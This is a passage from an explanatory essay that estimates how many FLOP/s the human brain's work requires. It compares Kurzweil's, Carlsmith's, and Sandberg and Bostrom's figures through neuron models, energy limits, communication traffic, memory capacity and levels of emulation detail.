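Among other things, it leaves out chance. A spike does not always release neurotransmitter, and the probability that it will varies from less than 0.1 at some release sites to more than 0.9 at others. Paul Christiano thought that a program could imitate this with little computation by drawing from a simple probability distribution. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

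Multiplying 10^13 to 10^15 events by 1 to 100 operations gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the synapses.

This calculation charges nothing for a synapse between spikes. A program that works this way is event-driven, meaning that it keeps a queue of coming spikes and jumps from one to the next. A time-driven program moves forward in small fixed steps. Many simulations combine the two, updating neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of simulating one second this way as roughly

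c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where N is the number of neurons, dt the length of a step in seconds, F the firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The cost of updating one neuron is c_U, and the cost of delivering one spike to one synapse is c_P.

If a program simulates 10^11 neurons in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and each neuron has 10^4 synapses and fires once a second, the program makes 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries every second. Updating a neuron generally takes more computation than delivering a spike, so neuron updates account for most of the computation, even though there are 10,000 synapses for every neuron.

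### Deciding whether to fire

The number of operations needed to update a simulated neuron depends on the model. In 2004, Eugene Izhikevich compared several models by how many operations each needs to simulate one neuron for one millisecond, and how many known features of real neurons' firing each can reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom reprint his figures. The last column of the table multiplies his operation counts by 1,000 milliseconds per second and 10^11 neurons.

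| Model of a neuron | Features reproduced | FLOP per millisecond | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 3 | 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 5 | 10 | 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | 21 | 13 | 1.3 × 10^15 |
| Hindmarsh–Rose | 18 | 120 | 1.2 × 10^16 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 19 | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10^17 |

An integrate-and-fire model adds up its inputs and fires when the sum crosses a threshold. The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses differential equations to track the currents through different kinds of channel in the membrane. Izhikevich's model replaces these with two much simpler equations, which he designed to reproduce the same behavior without representing the channels.

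His model therefore reproduces slightly more features than Hodgkin–Huxley with about one ninetieth of the computation. The comparison is slightly biased against Hodgkin–Huxley, because Izhikevich counted a feature as missing if he could not find suitable settings in a reasonable time. Still, it shows that much of the computation in a biologically detailed model can come from its method of producing spikes, and that another program could produce similar spikes with far less computation.

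The estimate also depends on the time step. Carlsmith cites a study in which networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronised correctly only with time steps as short as 0.001 milliseconds, which require a thousand times as many updates as the one-millisecond steps other modellers use. But a program may not have to update every neuron at every step. Sarpeshkar appears to count operations for the Hodgkin–Huxley equations only when a neuron fires, at 1,200 operations per spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 neurons would then need 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table.

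In one experiment that Carlsmith lists, an integrate-and-fire model with a moving threshold, which takes little computation, predicted about 60 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type in the cortex, and 82 per cent of those of an interneuron. A real cell does not respond identically each time, so predicting every spike is not always possible. A review of several simple models found that they predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the spikes that could be predicted in pyramidal cells, and 60 to 100 per cent in fast-spiking interneurons.

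These are good results for such small programs, but the tests were easier than what a neuron faces in a living brain. The experimenters used neurons outside the body and injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing any processing in the dendrites. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions have to be. If the brain mainly uses average firing rates, which Carlsmith guesses is often but not always the case, a model can get many individual spikes wrong and still be accurate enough.

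His best guess is that running a Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron, at about 10^17 FLOP/s, would be more than the job requires.

### What a single neuron may compute

The models in the table treat a neuron as a single point. Real dendrites branch widely and contain channels that let them produce their own spikes before any signal reaches the cell body. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Dendritic spikes use energy, so they probably do something useful.

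The processes inside a neuron can do useful work that takes little computation to reproduce. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them avoid collisions, and researchers think that the processes in its dendrites and cell body calculate logarithms, multiply and add. A program could do that arithmetic directly, without simulating the biology.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested a more general limit. Suppose that each piece of dendrite adds up some of the neuron's inputs and applies a nonlinear rule to the sum. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more of these rules than there are inputs. Carlsmith works through an example with 1,000 inputs, charging one operation for each addition and ten for each rule:

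- A point neuron needs 1,000 additions and one rule, or 1,010 operations.
- A neuron with ten dendritic units needs 10 × (100 + 10) operations for the units and 20 to combine their results, or 1,120.

Adding the dendrites increases the computation required by only 11 per cent. Even if there were as many units as inputs, it would increase by a factor of about 11.

This argument assumes that the program processes every input at every step, so it is much weaker against an estimate that counts only spikes. If 1,000 synapses each receive one spike per second, an average of one spike arrives per millisecond, and adding it takes one operation. But if the neuron has 100 dendritic units and the program recalculates each of them every millisecond, using ten operations each time, the dendrites add 1,000 operations per millisecond. That is 1,000 operations per spike, the same as Kurzweil's 10^3 operations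 per event. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^17 FLOP/s, a hundredth of his 10^19, because the neurons here fire once a second and his acted 200 times a second.

The most striking evidence for a higher estimate of the computation needed comes from work by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses in its 2020 preprint. They fed random patterns of spikes to a detailed simulation of one pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex, with 1,278 synaptic inputs, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the simulated cell's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond. Networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer did not fit well, but a network of seven layers, with 128 channels in each, accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in voltage and predicted spikes very accurately.

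Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They respond to the local voltage as well as to the neurotransmitter, and their effects last a relatively long time, so the result of one input depends on recent inputs nearby. When the researchers removed the NMDA currents from the simulated cell, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict its behaviour.

Carlsmith worked out what the seven-layer network costs to run. In the first layer, 128 channels each combine 1,278 inputs over 35 time steps, and in each of the other six, 128 channels combine 128 inputs over 35 steps:

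1,278 × 35 × 128 + 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 ≈ 9 million multiplications and additions per millisecond.

A multiplication and an addition make two operations, so one cell needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. With 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 200 times Kurzweil's upper bound and 200,000 times his figure of 10^16.

There are several reasons not to adopt that number. The size of the network sets an upper limit on the computation needed for the prediction, and Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might do as well. They also required very precise predictions, which a brain may not need. Multiplying by 10^11 assumes that every neuron is as complicated as this large cell with its 1,278 inputs, but most neurons are granule cells, which have far fewer inputs.

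It also does not follow that a neuron can do whatever the network can do. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane cannot do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real layer 5 neuron a task the network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. If one could, that would be strong evidence that simple models leave out too much.

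The experiment can also support the opposite conclusion. In an earlier version of the paper, the team reported that its network ran about 2,000 times faster than the detailed simulation it imitated. Carlsmith used this to guess, very loosely, that simulating every neuron in the brain at the detailed simulation's level of detail would take 10^24 FLOP/s. The network used about three orders of magnitude less computation while keeping nearly all of the cell's behaviour, and further work might reduce the computation more.

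### Which input moves the result most

With all the inputs on the table, it is possible to compare how much the uncertainty in each one matters.

| Input | Range | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 61 to 99 billion | 1.6 times |
| Number of synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10 times |
| Events per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 (Kurzweil used 200) | 10 times (2,000 times) |
| Operations per event | 1 to 100 (Kurzweil used 1,000) | 100 times (1,000 times) |
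| FLOP/s for each neuron's firing | 5 × 10^3 to 2 × 10^10 | 4 million times |

Better cell counts would hardly change the estimate. The best-supported correction is to replace Kurzweil's firing rate with a realistic one, which lowers his totals a great deal. Unless one uses Kurzweil's values, the choice of neuron model affects the estimate more than all the other inputs combined.

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s therefore depends mostly on his view that fairly simple models of synapses and neurons are good enough. Several of the experts he interviewed supported this view, expecting models simpler than Hodgkin–Huxley to be adequate, and artificial neural networks do difficult tasks with even simpler units. Other experts were more uncertain or leaned towards higher figures. Carlsmith warns that his interviewees were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low estimates.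 The range is meant to cover learning as well as signalling, and it assumes that everything else in the brain adds comparatively little. He finds these claims plausible, but not at all clearly true.

### From groups of neurons down to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail at which someone might try to emulate a brain, and estimated the computation for eight of them. Each estimate is roughly the number of items a program must track, times the operations each item needs per step, times the steps per second.

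| Level | What the program follows | Items | FLOP per item per step | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
| 4 | Spikes of single neurons | 10^15 | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| 5 | Voltages and currents in small compartments of each neuron | 10^15 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| 6 | Concentrations of small molecules in each compartment | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
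| 7 | Concentrations of proteins | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| 9 | Where the complexes are in the cell | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

They left the first two levels blank, along with the last, which covers quantum effects. Level 1 consists of high-level programs like those of classic AI, and level 2 treats each brain area as a module with its own function. Component counting cannot produce a figure for these two levels, which are the closest to Kurzweil's functional simulation. The modules are easy to count, but nobody knows how many operations a module needs until someone has written it.

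Finer levels need more computation because smaller things are more numerous, take more numbers to describe, and often change faster. From level 4 to level 5, the number of items stays at 10^15, but each item needs a hundred times as many operations per step, and the steps are a tenth as long. From level 5 to level 6, most of the increase comes from tracking a hundred different substances in each compartment. The largest increase by far, a factor of 10^13, is from level 9 to level 10, which has 10,000 times as many items and needs a billion times as many steps because molecules move so quickly.

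At levels 4 and 5, the published totals do not match the figures they are based on. The three factors at level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the published total, and Carlsmith also noticed this discrepancy. At level 5, the source says a compartment needs 10^3 operations per millisecond, which gives a total of 10^21 FLOP/s. The published total is 10^22 because it counts 10^3 operations for every tenth of a millisecond.

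A separate estimate in the roadmap's appendix contains a larger error. It assumes 10^11 neurons with 10^4 compartments each, simulates every compartment with Hodgkin–Huxley equations, and arrives at 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. This figure is 10^15 compartments multiplied by 1,200 operations, but 1,200 operations simulate a compartment for only one millisecond, so a full second takes 1.2 × 10^21. Numbers from this literature should be recalculated before they are reused. Sandberg and Bostrom described their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates and "quite debatable", and errors by a factor of ten or even a thousand are small compared with the differences between distant levels.

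The level of detail can affect the estimate more than the size of the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has 0.1 per cent as many synapses as a human brain, so at any one level it should need about a thousandth of the computation. A mouse brain at level 6 would therefore need 10^22 FLOP/s, a thousand times as much as a human brain at level 4, even with the level 4 total corrected to 10^19. Carlsmith reports that Henry Markram, who led a project to simulate brain tissue in biological detail, estimated 10^18 FLOP/s for a very detailed simulation of the human brain and about 4 × 10^29 for a molecular one.

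In a poll at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, most participants expected an emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6, which spans 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, researchers still do not know which biological details a faithful emulation requires. The uncertain details include particular proteins, as well as the electrical junctions, glia and diffusing chemicals that a count of spikes leaves out. Hundreds of neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecule, could be acting in different combinations, and their contribution to the brain's information processing is poorly understood.

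Including one of these processes in a model would not necessarily require much more computation, because slow processes need fewer updates. Neuropeptides can act for a long time because the brain has no specific mechanism for clearing them. Changes in gene expression take minutes to hours, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that a program could simulate them in much longer time steps than it uses for spikes.

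The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate. They think that one weight per synapse is very probably too simple, and that a handful of changing quantities would cover most of what researchers have observed, though some models of the chemistry include more than 30 substances. The computation needed also depends on how often the program must update those quantities. Ten operations at each of 10^15 synapses add 10^16 FLOP/s if performed once a second, and 10^19 FLOP/s if performed every millisecond.

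## Checking the estimate against energy, communication and memory

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s, depending on what a program has to simulate in the brain. Some facts about the whole brain can narrow this range even if we don't know what its regions do. The brain's energy supply puts an upper bound on its computation, but only with an extra assumption. The message traffic between neurons can be compared with that in computers, but it gives no bound. Tests of what people remember give a rough lower bound on the brain's storage, but not on its speed.

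### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always releases heat. Suppose a memory cell could contain either a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0. The cell now has half as many possible states. Its entropy, which is Boltzmann's constant k multiplied by the logarithm of the number of possible states, therefore falls by k ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the entropy of the surroundings has to rise by at least as much. At absolute temperature T, this means releasing heat of at least

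E = k × T × ln 2.

Carlsmith applies this to a brain that uses 20 watts, the top of the usual range of 10 to 20. He takes its temperature to be 310 kelvin, since its heat has to leave through blood and skull at about body temperature:

E = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 joules per second ÷ 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second.

The brain may spend 40 per cent of its energy on upkeep, such as making proteins, but excluding that energy would cut the limit by less than half. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) counts only the 3.7 watts it assigns to spikes in the cortex, and its limit is still 1.2 × 10^21. Anders Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives a higher limit of 1.6 × 10^22 because it uses 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The formula gives that number if one uses the base-10 logarithm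 of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, so the lower whole-brain limit looks correct.

### From erasures to operations

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) explains that converting this limit into FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary multiplication turns two n-bit numbers into one, so it erases at least n bits, and the intermediate steps usually erase more. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts a realistic total at n log n bits, while Carlsmith cites a study in which the most efficient of several existing multiplier designs erases 8n² bits. The table divides 7 × 10^21 by each of these, using base-2 logarithms.

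| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Upper limit (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per operation | 1 | 7 × 10^21 |
| 8-bit numbers, n bits | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 32-bit numbers, n log n bits | 160 | 4 × 10^19 |
| 8-bit numbers, 8n² bits | 512 | 10^19 |
| 32-bit numbers, 8n² bits | 8,192 | 9 × 10^17 |

These are limits for an electronic computer that runs on 20 watts at body temperature. They apply to the brain only if its operations resemble a computer's, and Landauer's principle does not imply that they do.

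In theory, a machine can compute while erasing almost no information. If it multiplies two numbers and keeps one of them, it can usually recover the other from the product, so it has lost no information. Finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous number of operations, but it need not erase anything either, because each product has only one pair of prime factors. If the brain worked this way, its energy supply would put no useful limit on the FLOP/s needed to match it.

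The upper bound therefore also requires that a useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or releases at least as much heat as erasing one would, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan both told Carlsmith that they expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception discards a huge amount of information. For example, trillions of photons reach the eye, and the result may be a decision to dodge a rock to the left.

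Carlsmith finds the evidence from the brain's machinery more persuasive. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* puts the energy of one spike at 2.3 × 10^-11 joules, enough to erase nearly eight billion bits. The brain is also warm and noisy, and it relies on diffusion, which is irreversible. Engineers trying to build computers that waste almost no energy need extremely precise devices, which are very different from neurons. Michael Frank, who works on such computers, still thought it possible that some nearly reversible process contributes to the brain's computation.

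A 2025 preprint, *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reaches the opposite conclusion about efficiency. It estimates that the brain can perform at most 6.24 × 10^18 operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. At Landauer's minimum, this would take 2.37 watts. The preprint allots about 3 watts to computing and communication, so it concludes that the brain uses only 1.26 times the minimum power. But this calculation assumes that the brain performs all those operations, and at the 64-bit precision of a scientific computer. The measured energy of a spike is a better guide to efficiency than an assumed operation count, and *Information thermodynamics* (2024), a review of the physics of neural computation, also finds that the brain uses far more energy than the minimum.

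If the two claims hold, they rule out any need for the 10^25 FLOP/s or more that Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for simulations that follow the brain's chemistry. Such a simulation would use most of its computation to reproduce chemistry that does no computing. Kurzweil's 10^16 is 700,000 times below the limit, so the limit doesn't help decide whether that figure is too high or too low.

### The energy of a nerve impulse

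A tighter limit comes from the energy that the brain's own signals use. Merkle worked it out in 1989 for axons with a fatty coating called myelin. The coating has a gap about every millimetre, and the impulse jumps from gap to gap. He treated the membrane at one gap, together with the coated stretch next to it, as a capacitor of 9 × 10^-13 farads that discharges and recharges through 0.11 volts each time an impulse passes:

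½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

He assumed that 10 watts of the brain's power go to useful computation. Dividing that by 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump gives at most 2 × 10^15 one-millimetre jumps per second.

Merkle needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synaptic events. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. At a millisecond per synapse, a signal can pass through at most 100 synapses in a row in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That is one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

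This is the weakest step, because it follows a signal along a single chain of neurons. An axon branches and reaches thousands of other synapses at the same time, so the true number per millimetre could be much higher. However, Merkle probably allowed too much energy for impulses. *Energetics of the brain and AI* attributes only about 13 per cent of the brain's energy use to spiking, or 2.6 watts out of 20, which reduces his total to about 5 × 10^14.

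Lennie's estimate of the energy per spike, which underlies Carlsmith's firing rates, avoids the problem of distance. At about 2.6 × 10^-10 joules per spike, 10 watts would support roughly one spike per neuron every two seconds, or 5 × 10^13 to 5 × 10^14 synaptic events per second.

Both calculations are hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's second total, which is for copying a particular person. That total assumes 10^16 synaptic events per second, which would take 50 watts at Merkle's estimate of the energy used per event. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 for functional simulation does not depend on that assumption. Merkle himself, after also considering the retina and the number of synapses, arrived at a range of 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

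### Measuring the traffic between neurons

A computer spends time and energy moving numbers as well as calculating with them. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* lists about 0.15 picojoules for a 16-bit floating-point operation and about 5 picojoules for fetching one bit from main memory. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses about as much energy as 500 operations on it. A figure in FLOP/s leaves out the time and energy spent moving numbers, and the arithmetic units sit idle if the numbers arrive too slowly.

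Traversed edges per second (TEPS) measures this kind of traffic. The test gives a computer a large random graph, a set of points joined by lines called edges. Starting from one point, the computer visits all of that point's neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. The search involves very little arithmetic, but the computer must keep fetching data from unpredictable locations.

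Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, applied the measure to the brain for AI Impacts. She treated neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counted each spike that reaches a synapse as one edge followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for each neuron, the brain scores

1.8 × 10^14 × 0.1 = 0.18 × 10^14 TEPS at the low end, and

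3.2 × 10^14 × 2 = 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS at the high end.

The best supercomputer on the test at the time, Sequoia, scored 2.3 × 10^13. By this measure, the brain was between one and thirty times as powerful as Sequoia.

The brain's TEPS score is the number of synaptic events per second, so it adds no new evidence about the brain. The measure is useful because it compares the brain with a computer's speed at passing messages. But it counts a message sent across the whole brain the same as one sent to a neighboring cell, and it ignores what the receiving neuron does with the message.

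AI Impacts then converted the score into operations. Eight leading supercomputers performed roughly 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, and a brain with the same ratio would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith a similar comparison with the V100, a graphics processor that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Christiano guessed that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves 10 times as much within the chip and 300 times as much to other chips. If the brain communicates less than the chip, perhaps it also computes less, and 10^14 FLOP/s would be enough.

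These conversions assume that the brain has the same balance between communication and computation as a particular machine, but that balance varies between machines. The result also depends on which feature of the brain is matched. Carlsmith notes that storing one byte for each of the brain's synapses would take about 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Arguments of this kind have produced answers more than four orders of magnitude apart, and he gives them little weight.

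### How much a person remembers

Kurzweil made two estimates of the brain's memory, corresponding to his two estimates of its speed. For functional memory, he assumed 10^7 "chunks" of knowledge at 10^6 bits each, or 10^13 bits in total. For a copy of the brain's connections, he assumed 10^14 connections at 10^4 bits each, or 10^18 bits.

Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research (not the physicist of the energy limit), estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that people retain about 10^9 bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many tests used true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a faint memory would show up in the score. Often a second group who had never seen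 the material took the same test, to measure how much people could get right by guessing. Landauer converted the difference between the two groups' scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying.

The learning rate was close to two bits per second for every kind of material. Seventy years is about 2.2 × 10^9 seconds, so even a person who never slept would take in only about 4 × 10^9 bits in that time, or half a gigabyte. Learning Kurzweil's 10^13 bits at that rate would take about 160,000 years.

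| Estimate | What it covers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | Facts and impressions that people can show they retain | 10^9 |
| Kurzweil, functional memory | 10^7 chunks × 10^6 bits | 10^13 |
| Synaptic strengths | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 4.7 bits | 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, connections | 10^14 connections × 10^4 bits | 10^18 |
| John von Neumann, cited by Merkle | Every nerve impulse in a lifetime | 10^20 |

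The estimates differ by eleven orders of magnitude because they measure different things. Von Neumann's counts messages sent, most of which leave no lasting record. Kurzweil's functional estimate and Landauer's measure more similar things, and the gap between them comes from the size of a chunk. Dividing Landauer's 10^9 bits among 10^7 chunks leaves only 100 bits per chunk. That may be enough to pick out a new face from all the faces a person could tell apart, if the brain has already learned how faces vary. A program without this background knowledge needs many more bits to store the face, and the knowledge also takes up memory.

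The two estimates based on connections differ mainly in the level of detail. The 4.7 bits are the measured minimum for a synapse's strength. (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* gives this as 4.7 distinguishable *states*, which would be only 2.2 bits, but its total of 10^15 bytes is consistent with the larger value.) A copy of the brain also has to record which neurons each synapse connects, and identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. Strength and wiring together need well under 100 bits per connection, so nearly all of Kurzweil's 10^4 bits must describe the synapse's internal state. It is not known whether a copy needs that information.

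Landauer's figure comes closest to a lower bound, since a machine that matched people on his tests would have to retain about as much as they do. The figure leaves out working memory and skills such as riding a bicycle, so a machine that could do everything people do would need more. The synaptic estimates are of how much the hardware could hold, but Merkle warns that the brain is highly redundant and may not use all of that capacity for memory. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the hardware has so much more capacity than the facts require. If so, a machine with only 10^9 bits could pass his tests and still be much less capable than a person.

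None of these figures implies a particular speed, because a program may use a stored number a thousand times a second or once a year. But a computer fast enough to run a simulation can still have too little memory for it. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights for his brain simulation, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step.

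### Combining estimates that disagree

Averaging all these results would be misleading. The energy limit is an upper bound, and the brain's actual computation may be far below it. Most of the other figures are estimates of an amount of computation that would be enough, so if one of them is correct, a higher figure from another method does not refute it. It is hard to judge how likely each one is to be correct. The TEPS score, the energy used by spikes and the count of synaptic events also share inputs, so they are close to being one piece of evidence.

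Carlsmith judged in 2020 that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough for the brain's tasks, and that there is a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He based this mostly on his range from component counting, 10^13 to 10^17. Much of his confidence about 10^21 came from the energy argument. The amount of energy the brain's machinery wastes, and the fact that other methods mostly gave lower numbers, persuaded him more than Landauer's principle itself.

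He also saw ways the estimate could be too low. A simulation might have to update every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrives. It might even need finer time steps, since some neurons in an owl's auditory system detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith argues that these possibilities are not independent, so having many of them raises the chance that at least one is right by less than it might seem. If synapses do complicated work that no simpler program can reproduce, dendrites probably do too, and if experts are wrong to simplify one, they are probably wrong to simplify the other.

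In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) adds that he found the reasons for going below his range more compelling than the reasons for going above it. One reason is that counting components gives far too high a figure for a V100, a chip whose speed is known. It has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, which can switch 10^9 times a second. At one operation per switch, that makes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Brains are not chips, and a synapse may do more than a transistor, but the example shows how large the error can be when one counts parts without knowing how they work together.

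He gives detailed probabilities only for the narrower question of how many FLOP/s it would take to run a model that performs the brain's tasks and has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Each unit and connection would have roughly the same role as its counterpart in the brain.

| FLOP/s required | Probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | 30% |
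| 10^17 to 10^21 | 20% |
| Above 10^21 | 5% |

Kurzweil's 10^16 is in the middle of the third band, so the probability that it would be enough for such a model is between 45 and 75 per cent. Spreading the band's probability evenly over its two orders of magnitude gives about 60 per cent. The probability that 10^16 would be enough to perform the tasks by any method should be higher, because a program that does not imitate neurons might need less computation. For the same reason, Carlsmith can think 10^15 is more likely than not enough for the tasks while giving it only a 45 per cent chance of being enough for the model.

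He describes these as rough subjective probabilities about unsettled science, and says they were still shifting in the last stages of his work. He is not a neuroscientist and had not checked the communication estimates. He was also surprised by how often basic claims about the brain had turned out to be wrong. For example, textbooks long said the brain had ten glial cells for every neuron, until better counts put the ratio at about one to one.

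Later work has mostly adopted Carlsmith's numbers without testing them, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* does, and has sometimes misreported them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports that his four methods converge on 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. Those figures are the two thresholds in his conclusion, and his preferred range from component counting is 10^13 to 10^17. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* gives a much higher recent figure, 6.24 × 10^18, which is in a range to which Carlsmith gave 20 per cent probability. But it estimates the brain's maximum output, so it is compatible with the view that a program could do the same work with less computation.

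## Choosing the level at which to represent a brain region

Estimates of the brain's computation differ in large part because they assume different levels of representation, where the level is the smallest unit that a model describes explicitly. A coarse model of a brain region reproduces what the region does to its inputs and ignores how its cells do it. This takes little computation, but somebody must first understand what the region does. A fine model copies the cells and their connections, which takes far more computation but may produce the right behaviour even if its builders don't know what the region is for.

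Moravec described this trade-off on the website Edge. For his figure of 10^14 calculations per second, he assumed programs at the scale of edge detectors, which use a few hundred thousand calculations a second to do the job of a few hundred neurons. Representing every neuron would take more computation, maybe a lot more, because it rules out programs that do the group's job more efficiently. But it would also "simplify the search", since nobody would have to discover efficient methods for edge detection and the other jobs that groups of this size do. He thought that, given good models of neurons and a wiring diagram, only a daunting amount of measuring and computing would remain.

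### Three ways to model 300 neurons

Suppose 300 neurons together detect edges in part of an image. By Moravec's figures, each neuron needs 1,000 calculations per second. By Kurzweil's, each neuron has 1,000 connections that each act 200 times a second, and each of those actions needs 10^3 calculations if the model includes the nonlinear behaviour of dendrites.

| Model | Calculation | Operations per second | What its builder must know |
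|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 300 × 1,000 | 3 × 10^5 | What the group does, and the form of its output |
| One operation per synaptic event | 300 × 1,000 × 200 | 6 × 10^7 | 300,000 connections and their strengths |
| 10^3 operations per synaptic event | 300 × 1,000 × 200 × 1,000 | 6 × 10^10 | The connections, and how each dendrite combines its signals |

The most detailed model needs 200,000 times as much computation as the edge detector. Kurzweil put the reduction at only about a thousandfold because he compared 10^19 with 10^16, and the 10^16 figure already includes his safety margin.

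The saving also depends on how often neurons fire. At one spike per second instead of 200, the synaptic events take 3 × 10^5 operations, as many as the edge detector. A working model must also calculate when each neuron fires, which takes about 4 × 10^6 operations per second with Izhikevich's simple equations and 4 × 10^8 with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. A simple spiking model therefore needs about 14 times as many operations as the edge detector, and a detailed one needs more than a thousand times as many.

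Sandberg and Bostrom observe that fine simulations need huge quantities of simple information, whereas coarse ones need a small amount of very complex information. An edge detector might take ten lines of code, but its programmer has to know that these neurons detect edges. The builder of the spiking model has to measure 300,000 connection strengths but doesn't need to know what the neurons do.

Simulating a brain region in fine detail still requires some understanding of how the brain works. Sandberg and Bostrom note that researchers need theories to recognise which data matter, and some knowledge of the brain's larger-scale behaviour to test whether a simulation works.

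### The argument that the level is the hard part

Kurzweil expected brain research to supply the software for a machine of 10^16 calculations per second. That expectation depends on four premises:

1. A program can do a region's job without copying its cells.
2. The region's job has a simpler description than the cells that do it.
3. Researchers can find that description.
4. Programs for separate regions will work together as a brain.

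If all four are true, most of the remaining difficulty is in deciding which details to keep in each region. Kurzweil comes close to this conclusion in *The Singularity Is Near*. He writes that most details of the brain are random, so researchers don't need to model every dimple on every dendrite, but they do have to distinguish the critical details from noise. In *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine* (2007), he spoke of the value of "modeling systems at the right level".

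### Separating a region's job from its cells

A program can emulate an old computer by reproducing the bits in its memory and the way its processor changes them, without simulating the electronics. This works because of what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. When processes in a system differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or time, the larger or slower ones can be insensitive to the details of the smaller or faster ones. For example, physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and fades without following its atoms. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so predicting its large movements requires simulating the small ones too.

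Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several levels at which the brain might have such a cut-off. A model might replace a synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals and changes its strength, or replace individual molecules with their concentrations. They consider it perhaps less likely that a model could replace the activity of single neurons with that of minicolumns, small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex. Kurzweil's functional simulation needs a cut-off at the level of minicolumns or higher. Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no such cut-off.

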